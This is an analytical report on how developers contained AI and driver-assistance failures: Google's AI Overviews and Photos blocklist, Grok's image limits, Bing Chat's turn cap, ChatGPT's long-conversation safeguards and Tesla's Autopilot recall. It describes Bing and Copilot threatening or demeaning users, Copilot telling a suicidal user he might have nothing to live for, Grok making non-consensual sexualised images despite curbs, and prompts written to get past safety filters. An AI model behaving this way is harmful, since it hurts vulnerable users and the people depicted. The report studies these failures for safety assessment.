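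Other wordings of the queries still produced an AI Overview. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, gave "lft reference range" as an example, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). LFT usually stands for liver function test, so a patient holding a printed result might well type that phrase. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026) also reports that slightly reworded questions could still bring up summaries. Summaries on cancer and mental health that The Guardian had criticised stayed up too, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*.

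Google does not comment on individual removals. It told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate". It also said it makes broad improvements when summaries lack context.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a failure. A range can be correct for a typical adult and still mislead a particular patient. If only false statements count, many of the liver summaries may not be failures. A better definition includes any answer that could wrongly reassure someone who is ill, because delaying treatment can harm that patient even if the range is accurate on average. Under that definition those summaries are failures too, and withdrawing the summaries for two phrasings leaves most of the problem in place.

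Google could reasonably have withheld summaries for many more queries. Searching Photos for a blocked animal returns nothing, but a blocked query in Search still returns the ordinary results, which may well include a hospital's page on the same test. Withholding summaries for every question about laboratory ranges would have been somewhat less convenient for users, but it would have covered far more variants than blocking two exact questions.

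#### "Disregard" and after

In May 2026, people noticed that a Google search for "disregard" no longer led with a definition. The AI Overview replied "Understood. Message disregarded", with a large blank space that pushed the dictionary entry down the page, according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026). Searches for "ignore", "stop" and "remember" had similar results. MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* reports that Google's head of search later confirmed that the system had treated the query as a command.

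On 22 May Google said a fix for "action-related queries" would come soon. That day it stopped showing an AI Overview for "disregard", while "ignore" and "skip" still failed, according to a story from The Verge republished in TechYes' *Google ai overviews search disregard* (2026). Removing the Overview for that one query was reasonable as containment.

Three weeks later the same kind of failure appeared with whole phrases. A user who searched for "you mean a lot to me", hoping to learn how people use the phrase, got the reply "the feeling is mutual". Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, repeated the search on 15 June and got a similar result. Other affectionate phrases produced a mix of explanations and endearments. Mehta wrote that the promised fix had not yet arrived. By late June PPC Land (2026) described the "ignore" bug as a brief disruption, which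 may be true of the single words but does not show whether searches for phrases worked.

No later published check seems to have retested the liver questions. The nearest recent figure is an average over all subjects. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported in November that about one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews lacks support in the sources the summary cites. An unsupported claim may still be true, and the rate for health could be better or worse than the average. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that outsiders currently can't measure the harm at all, because when AI health advice hurts someone, no record of it exists outside the platform. Anyone can type a reworded question and see whether a summary appears, but finding out how many patients typed it and what they did next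 would require Google's data.

### The limits on Grok's images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In summer 2025 xAI gave it an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around the turn of the year, users had Grok alter photographs of real people to show them in underwear or bikinis. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok generated tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. X first restricted image editing to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could make such images but still let paying users make them.

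On 14 January 2026 the company announced a stronger limit. It had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in clothes such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The limit applied to everyone on X, including paying subscribers. The statement refers to the Grok account, which replies to users publicly on X, but people can also use Grok privately as a chatbot.

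Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, tested the private chatbot by uploading ordinary clothed photographs of themselves and asking for sexualised versions. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua. It did so in 31 cases despite a warning that the person in the picture was vulnerable, and in 17 after the reporter said the image would be used to humiliate that person. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that the chatbot was still generating such images.

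This is strong evidence about the chatbot, even with a small sample. Reuters did not report how many of the same requests Grok fulfilled before the limit, so coverage can't be calculated exactly. Even if Grok had fulfilled all 55 before, the measures prevented at most 10 of them, or 18%, and the true figure could be zero. These results should be read with some caution because the first round of tests began on the day of the announcement, when the company may still have been installing its changes.

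The public account, by contrast, was no longer producing "the same flood of sexualized imagery", according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. So the limit seems to have had a considerable effect on the public account and little or none on the chatbot. How much of the whole failure class it covered depends on how the images had been divided between the two, which only xAI knows. For example, if 80% had come from the public account and the limit stopped 90% of those, coverage would be 72% even with the chatbot unchanged. Each public image probably did more damage because strangers saw it at once, although a user can post a privately made image just as easily.

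Other findings from the following months are harder to interpret. Euronews (2026) reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, also found that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals after the limit. An overwhelming majority of the user-generated content the group analysed in mid-January depicted nudity or sexual activity, but much of that content may fall outside the failure class, since nudity need not involve a real person. In June, Grok's platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). This does not show that Grok was still generating such images, because even a perfect block on new images would leave old ones online until somebody deleted them.

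Two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. They argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). The suits also allege that the spicy mode was "built to produce nudity", in the words of the Scripps News headline *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If they are right, the harmful images were close to what the product was meant to produce, and limiting one account leaves that design in place everywhere else.

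### The case for a blocklist

Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the 2015 incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". Mitchell told The New York Times that people rarely need software to find a gorilla, whereas labelling a Black person as one perpetuates a vicious stereotype.

The size of the service strengthens this argument. Google Photos had about 500 million users in 2018. Suppose each of them stored 200 photos of people, for a total of 100 billion. A retrained classifier that made the mistake once in a billion photos would be extraordinarily good, but it would still put the insulting label on 100 photos. Confirming such a low rate before release would take billions of test photos. Deleting the label prevents all of these errors the same day, and the developer can be sure of that without testing the model.

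A company can restrict a label without deleting it. In 2020 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch showed that Google's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun", but called the object a "tool" when the group lightened the hand. Google afterwards displayed "gun" only when the software was highly certain, according to Kayser-Bril. In the example of the two friends, raising the threshold for "gorilla" from 0.5 to 0.9 would remove the label from their photo and leave it on clear pictures of gorillas. But a classifier can be confidently wrong, and a photo of a person that scored 0.95 would still be labelled "gorilla". That risk may be acceptable for a mislabelled tool, but Google decided that it was not for the gorilla label, which is a defensible choice on the figures above.

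The same reasoning gives much weaker support to the liver block. That block covered only two of the many ways to ask for the same information, so certainty about those two was of little use when answers to the other wordings could do just as much harm. The reasoning also doesn't explain why the Photos block had to stay in place for at least eight years without any public account of the classifier's progress. Google could have kept the label hidden from users, kept testing the classifier with the list switched off, and published how often it still mistook people for apes.

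## Capping the length of conversations

A blocklist helps little when a problem develops over a conversation and no single message causes it. Microsoft faced this problem with Bing Chat in February 2023 and limited conversation length instead.

### Bing Chat and its cap

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, its search engine's chatbot, to a wider audience on 7 February 2023 (Willison, 2023, *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*). Within days people were posting screenshots of hostile replies. One user correctly said that the year was 2023, but Bing insisted that it was 2022 and replied "You have not been a good user", according to a transcript Willison published. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, Bing compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a 1990s murder (O'Brien, *Is Bing too belligerent?*).

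In a blog post on 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suspected that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft expected that most people would never see this because it took "a lot of prompting".

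Two days later, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one user message and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and clear the context, the text the model reads before it replies.

Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The second figure is little help in judging how the cap affected users, because 50 messages are 25 turns if replies count too, which is five times the limit. Microsoft did not publish the relevant figure, the share of conversations that used to run past five turns. Many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began raising the limits within a week.

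| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also wrote that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. But a user in an earlier, quieter trial had described a very similar conversation in a public support thread on 23 November 2022, more than two months before the wider release. Willison suspects nobody on the relevant teams had seen the thread.

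### Why length can matter

A language model writes each reply by continuing a text that includes the developer's hidden instructions, any search results and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. Once one of those replies is hostile, the model is continuing a text in which the assistant is hostile, so another hostile reply becomes more likely. The user may also respond with hostility, which further raises the likelihood.

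As a conversation grows, the instructions stay the same length. Instructions of 500 words make up half of a 1,000-word text but only 5% of a 10,000-word one. Models don't weight every word equally, so this share is only a rough guide to how much influence the instructions lose.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, gave Willison a more specific account. People wrote rude or strange messages for several turns until the model lost track of who had said what. Instead of replying, it then began predicting the user's next message, which is likely to be angry in a quarrel.

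Microsoft based its explanations on its engineers' experience in the first weeks and published no experiments with them. Later research supports the general idea that models drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which the model LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, moved significantly away from its assigned personality within eight rounds.

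The topic of a conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) analysed 15,000 user messages for each model it studied to see which ones came before a shift away from the model's usual assistant manner. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and other bounded tasks kept the models steady. Messages in which users disclosed emotional distress or pressed a model to reflect on its own nature made the models drift. Four turns about the chatbot's feelings may therefore be riskier than thirty about a spreadsheet, but a length cap would stop only the longer conversation.

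### Failures in short sessions

The cap could prevent only hostile replies that would have come after the fifth turn, and a user could still provoke more in a new session. Microsoft has not said when in a conversation the failures tended to occur, but some came early. The Associated Press found that Bing answered defensively after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes. A defensive answer is milder than a comparison with Hitler, though, so the cap may have prevented a larger share of the severe replies than of the mild ones.

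The daily limit did much less. A user with 50 turns could still hold ten five-turn sessions, and the limit made none of them safer.

At about the same time, Microsoft introduced filters that ended a conversation when a user encouraged Bing to talk about its opinions or feelings. Any improvement users noticed could therefore have come from the filters, the cap or both.

About a year later, Microsoft's chatbot, by then called Copilot, produced hostile replies without a long build-up. The Daily Dot's *'I can unleash my army of cyborgs'* reports that Copilot began making threats after users told it that its name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required humans to worship it. In another case, the data scientist Colin Fraser asked Copilot whether to "end it all". Copilot encouraged Fraser to live, then added in the same reply that Fraser might have nothing to live for.

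Microsoft said people had deliberately written prompts to get around its safety systems (Davalos and Bass, 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*). Fraser denied doing anything "sneaky or tricky". Microsoft strengthened its filters to detect and block "these types of prompts", so it again had to guess which wordings people would try next.

These cases count as the same kind of failure if it is defined as replies that threaten or demean the user. They don't show that the cap failed against long quarrels, because the SupremacyAGI prompt supplied the hostile character in the user's own message, which no limit on length can prevent. Microsoft had also changed the product many times between introducing the cap and these cases.

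### What Microsoft changed before raising the cap

Microsoft announced no technical fix when it first raised the limit, from five turns to six. It cited user feedback and said it was still working on how to bring back longer chats responsibly.

A more substantial change followed within days, when Parakhin announced a tagging system that "allows the model to disambiguate between different parts of the context", according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). The tags let the model distinguish the user's messages from its own replies and from search results, which addressed the confusion Parakhin had described. A new version of the hidden instructions also required the tags, and Parakhin said this new version was needed before sessions could have more turns. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported that the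 limit rose to eight on 4 March.

So there is good evidence that Microsoft worked on a mechanism before most of the increases, but weaker evidence that the work succeeded. Tags and instructions change the text the model receives, so they don't show that Microsoft altered the model itself. The company mentioned "improvements in the model" without describing them. When the limit reached ten, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no failure rates, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023).

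The later, higher limits provide an indirect test of whether anything besides the cap had improved. OnMSFT's *Microsoft ups Bing Chat's daily chat turn limit to 150* (2023) dates the next daily increase to 14 March, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* gives the new session limit of 15 turns, the length at which Microsoft had located the trouble. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reports a session limit of 30 turns from 1 June. By then the cap no longer blocked many of the sessions it was meant to prevent, so the old quarrels should have started to reappear if nothing else had improved.

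In September 2023 Parakhin wrote that "Nobody hits 30" and that the limit now served mostly to slow down bots, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). If few conversations get that long, the absence of new screenshots is weak evidence that long conversations are safe.

The cap was still a good way to contain the problem. Microsoft applied it ten days after release, before it had a fix for the confusion, and loosened it in small steps as the system changed. It tried 20 turns over a weekend "to see how things go", according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, and could have gone back to 15. However, people with long but harmless tasks lost their context every few minutes. That was tolerable for a few weeks in a preview of a search tool, but would be a poor permanent design for a chatbot that people use to write software.

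### Long conversations with ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI described a more dangerous failure that also depends on length. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

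OpenAI did not impose a five-turn cap. That month it had introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These leave the context unchanged and depend on the user to stop. In September it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which it said followed safety rules more consistently. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

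The updated model gave compliant answers in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations that it selected because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI wrote and graded both tests, but the second measures the failure it had admitted to, and Microsoft never published such a measurement for Bing.

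### Experiments on many-turn conversations

To isolate the effect of a conversation, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) gave models the same tasks in one message and in several. It used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. In the version with several messages, a simulated user first asks only how long the boy will take, then reveals one further fact per message.

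Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% when instructions arrived in fragments over several turns. When the same fragments arrived together as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the wording was not the main problem. The best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same task more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on their own wrong answers.

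These are task errors, not insults, so we can't infer anything about Bing's hostility from the size of the drop. The experiment does show how much a model's own earlier text can damage later replies, even in a short conversation. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the loss appeared as soon as the facts were split over two messages. A five-turn cap would have prevented almost none of this loss.

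Clearing the context looks more useful than the limit on turns. The figures below are GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the facts | Score |
|---|---|
| All in one message, as a list | 90.9 |
| One at a time | 59.1 |
| One at a time, then all restated in a last message | 76.6 |

The first and third rows both end with a message that contains every fact. The main difference is the earlier conversation, which still lowers the model's score by about 14 points. Starting a new session removes that conversation, but helps only if the user retypes all the facts. Bing told users to start a new session, but they had to do the retyping themselves.

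Shortening the context alone helps less. *FronTalk* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations about building web pages and cut a text limit from 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 10,000. One of the model's scores rose from 42.0 to 47.8, still far below the 76.1 it reached in a single turn.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse in multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models keep their abilities but misjudge what the user wants. If so, the loss is easier to repair than it looks. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) offer some support for this in *Found in Conversation*, where their training method restored small models to between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance.

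Newer commercial models still have the problem. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), simulated users revised their requests during the conversation, and accuracy fell by up to about 30%. GPT-5.5 was among the models that did worse as the changes became more complex. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first turn, although this may be because follow-up questions are harder.

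Safety can fail just as early. *TAF-MED* (2026) ran 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second. Of the conversations that began safely and later failed, seven in eight failed at the second turn. The second message also pressed the model in a new way, so the rise is not due to length alone. Still, a five-turn cap would have allowed all of those second-turn replies.

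### When the model needs the earlier messages

Some dangers become visible only over the course of a conversation, so clearing the context can do harm. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one per day, from a simulated user who gradually slid into psychosis. The three Claude 4.5 models began treating this as a possible clinical problem between days 3 and 6 and kept doing so for most of the script. Six others did so only from day 21 onward, and four never did.

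Each model had only one such conversation, and the later messages were more alarming in themselves. Still, the Claude 4.5 models did not become less cautious as the conversation grew longer. A five-turn cap would have deleted the user's earlier remarks about isolation and lack of sleep, which could have helped a model recognize what was happening.

Whereas Bing cleared its sessions, OpenAI in May 2026 described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one ChatGPT conversation into later ones for a limited time. It also trained the model to recognise risk that builds up gradually. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The company gave no starting rates, so the 50% could mean a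 rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

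## Changing driver warnings by over-the-air recall

OpenAI's reminders to take a break left part of the fix to the user. Carmakers rely on people much more, because the driver is responsible for catching a driver-assistance system's mistakes.

In December 2023, Tesla issued recall 23V838, mainly to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise both the whole time.

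### How to read a recall remedy

The manufacturer writes both the description of the defect and the description of the remedy, so it is no surprise when the two match. Comparing the remedy with the crashes is more informative:

1. Read the defect statement. Check whether it names a cause and whether it takes in all the harm that investigators found.
2. Split the remedy into its parts.
3. Ask of each part whether it acts on a mechanism behind the crashes, whether it is on by default, and whether anyone can undo it.
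4. Look for kinds of crash that no part addresses.

Assessing each change in a remedy separately helps because one update can combine a strong change with several weak ones. Whether a change can be undone matters more for software than for hardware. A replacement wheel stays on the car, but a driver can switch off a setting in a menu, and the manufacturer can loosen a warning threshold in its next update without outsiders noticing.

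### The crashes behind the recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because of eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles, and in June 2022 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. The other 467 crashes killed 14 people and injured 54. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less severely. In 145, the car left the road where its tyres had little grip, such as on a wet surface. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer.

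For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been in view. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Of the 135 drivers whose response investigators could reconstruct, 82% did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's own criteria for an engaged driver. This is the most useful finding for judging the remedy, because a car that classifies an inattentive driver as attentive won't issue a warning. Louder warnings might have helped if drivers had been ignoring them.

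NHTSA also blamed the way Autopilot responds to manual steering. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, the wheel resisted and then Autosteer switched off. In the other manufacturers' systems that the agency tested, the driver could steer briefly and lane-keeping resumed automatically. Tesla's design can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving, and the name "Autopilot" may lead them to expect too much. The agency called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with such a permissive system.

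### Tesla's defect statement

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as Autosteer controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. These controls are the checks and alerts meant to keep the driver engaged. The report lists the cause only as "NR", for "not reported". To describe how the new component differs from the old one, Tesla wrote that the new one includes the remedy and the old one does not.

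The statement includes NHTSA's finding about weak checks on the driver but leaves out its findings about steering that resists the driver, the ease of switching Autopilot on, and the name. This wording makes extra checks and alerts look like a complete fix. A statement based on all of NHTSA's findings might have read: "Autopilot encourages drivers to stop watching the road, and its monitoring often fails to notice when they do." That would also have raised questions about the steering design.

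Tesla wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve NHTSA's investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The two sides had met between 16 October and 4 December 2023, and Tesla decided on the recall the next day. A company can build a good remedy for a defect it doesn't think exists, but it has less reason to go beyond what the regulator will accept.

### The five parts of the remedy

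NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five problems and Tesla's remedy for each. The agency describes only the single-pull option as one drivers must turn on, so the table treats the other parts of the remedies as on by default.

| Problem | Tesla's change | Does it act on the mechanism? | On by default? | Who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that Autosteer is off | An option to start Autopilot with a single pull; steering by hand then cancels cruise control too | Yes, for accidental overrides | No | The driver |
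| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights | Partly, since Autopilot still works there | Yes | Tesla |
| Drivers disengage as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments | Partly | Yes | Tesla, which has already altered it |
| Drivers stop paying attention during the trip | One-week suspension after repeated forced switch-offs | Only if the car detects the inattention | Yes | Tesla |
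| Alerts are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only | Only if the car gives an alert | Yes | Tesla |

The single-pull option is the best targeted of the five. Previously, the driver pulled a stalk twice to start Autopilot. If the driver then pushed the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA studied 55 such crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. With the option on, the same push cancels both features and the car slows noticeably, alerting the driver to take over.

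But on cars that were already on the road, drivers had to find the option in a menu and turn it on. They could turn it off just as easily, even while driving. Suppose one driver in ten used it and it prevented every accidental-override crash in their cars. Those crashes made up 24% of the 467, so the option would prevent about 2.4% of the total. The option also makes Autopilot easier to start, and NHTSA had named ease of engagement as one reason drivers trusted the system too much.

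The recall's change for driving off the highway leaves the stated problem in place. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, but drivers could still switch it on elsewhere after the recall. NHTSA describes the stricter checks as applying when the car approaches traffic controls. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Tesla on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The stricter checks would not apply at a junction where through traffic has no light or stop sign.

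Closer monitoring at the start of a trip can catch a driver who picks up a phone right after switching Autopilot on, but it does little about one whose mind wanders twenty minutes later. Tesla also changed this check's sensitivity and sampling window after the recall. NHTSA does not say whether the change made the check stricter or looser, but the change shows that a remedy can differ from the one in the filing within months.

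Suspension is a stronger measure than a larger font because it gives drivers a reason to change their habits. However, a driver must collect strikes before being suspended, and these mostly come from ignoring escalating warnings or receiving too many of them. Drivers like those in the investigation, who met the monitoring criteria and crashed anyway, might never have received a strike.

None of the five parts addresses loss of traction, which accounted for 31% of the crashes. A more attentive driver might slow down or switch Autopilot off when it rains, so the attention checks could help a little. But once the tyres lose their grip, the car usually leaves its lane too quickly for a warning to be useful.

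### The recall query

NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened the recall query, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024. It had found 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. None of these crashes had caused a reported injury or death, but this is weak evidence about severity, since only about 7% of the earlier crashes had caused one.

Without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven, nobody can tell from 20 crashes whether the crash rate fell. But the mix of crashes can be compared with the mix before the recall.

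| Type of crash | Before the recall | In cars with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hits something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of traction | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Accidental steering override | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions are almost identical, which is consistent with a remedy that did nothing or one that reduced all three types equally. They show no sign that the single-pull option reduced override crashes in particular, but the numbers are too small to rule that out. If override crashes had halved and the others had stayed the same, a sample of 20 would still include five or more override crashes about one time in eight.

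The count may also be incomplete. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting after receiving numerous reports from the company of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of those reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash (NHTSA, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

#### The test with the camera covered

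NHTSA's vehicle test centre tested the new software. Many Teslas have a cabin camera that watches the driver. With the camera covered, the testers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warning sequence began.

This testing was preliminary and covered only the start of the warnings, so the remedy could still have made them larger or changed how they escalate. The result might also be different with a working camera, but a driver who wants to avoid monitoring can cover the camera in seconds. Some older cars in the recall have no cabin camera, so the test may be close to everyday conditions for their drivers.

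#### Updates outside the recall

Tesla also released at least two related updates that were not part of the recall. They were meant to reduce crashes from hydroplaning, when a car slides on a film of water, and high-speed collisions in captive turn lanes, where traffic must turn. NHTSA had pointed out both conditions to Tesla before the recall, and later asked why the company had left these updates out of it.

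The hydroplaning update may be the only change that directly addressed loss of traction. Because Tesla sent it outside the recall, the company did not have to declare a defect, notify owners or report how many cars had received the software. The separate update also makes the recall harder to evaluate, because any later drop in wet-road crashes might be due to the update rather than the recall remedy.

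#### Installation and effect

By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8%) counted as remedied, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is far above the average for US recalls. Tesla had reached 90% by the end of March 2024, less than four months after filing.

These figures measure installation, so a car counts as remedied even if its driver has never turned on the single-pull option. To learn more about the recall's effect, NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars had the option active each week since the recall, and how many miles were driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy. It also asked whether Tesla had calculated what percentage of the relevant crashes each of the five parts would prevent. Ideally, a developer should make such an estimate before releasing a fix, so that everyone can check the results against it.

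Tesla's answers were due on 1 July 2024. As of early December 2026, the agency appears to have made no public decision on the query, more than two and a half years after opening it and long past its eight-month target. Safety experts cited by Krisher (2024) in *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes* say that if the agency finds the remedy inadequate, it could seek further changes, make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or force the company to disable Autopilot until it is fixed.

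### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

A second Tesla investigation concerns warnings that come too late or not at all. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can do more than Autopilot, including steering on city streets, but the driver must still supervise it. FSD relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to drop radar from its cars, it added software to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust degrade the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

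NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 because of four crashes. The number of crashes has since grown to nine, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

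The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day the company began work on an update to the detection software. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

One third is a poor result for a fix on crashes that its developer already knew about, and even that figure may overstate the effect. A crash could be "affected" without being prevented, since a slightly earlier alert might have changed nothing. Developers also knew about at least the fatal crash when they began the work, and fixes tend to do better on cases their designers have studied than on new ones. But nine crashes are very few. Even if they were a random sample of all such crashes, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

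In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA says in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that its concern extends to the updated software as well as the original, and it adds six recent incidents that may be related. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. If it finds a defect and Tesla refuses a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

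On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In the Autopilot recall, Tesla had made alerts larger because they were too easy to miss. The 2024 update made a different alert less noticeable, and NHTSA wants to know why Tesla made the change and whether anyone tested its effect on drivers.

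False alarms are one possible reason. If the software warns at every patch of low sun, drivers learn to ignore it, and a quieter alert annoys them less. NHTSA also requested counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the detection software, and details of any changes Tesla made to reduce false alarms. The agency could use those counts to calculate how often the software detects bad visibility.

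NHTSA also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of cameras' limits. The document's contents are not public. If the cameras can't see well enough in some conditions, better software may detect this sooner, but an over-the-air update can't add radar to a car without it. Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing the raw light signal eliminates the glare problem, and NHTSA has asked for the test results.

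Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. No finding or recall from this investigation appears to be public yet.

### Whether warnings can fix misuse

A warning prevents a crash only if the system gives it in time, the driver responds, and the response is enough. For a fix that consists of warnings:

coverage = share of cases with a timely warning × share of warned drivers who respond × share of responses that prevent the crash.

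Suppose, with invented figures, that the shares are 40%, 70% and 90%, which gives coverage of about 25%. If larger text raises the share of drivers who respond from 70% to 95%, coverage rises to 34%. If better monitoring instead raises the share of timely warnings from 40% to 80%, coverage doubles to 50%. A more prominent alert can't help when no alert appears. Most of Tesla's five changes address the driver's response or apply to short stretches of the trip, whereas the crash investigation pointed to the monitoring.

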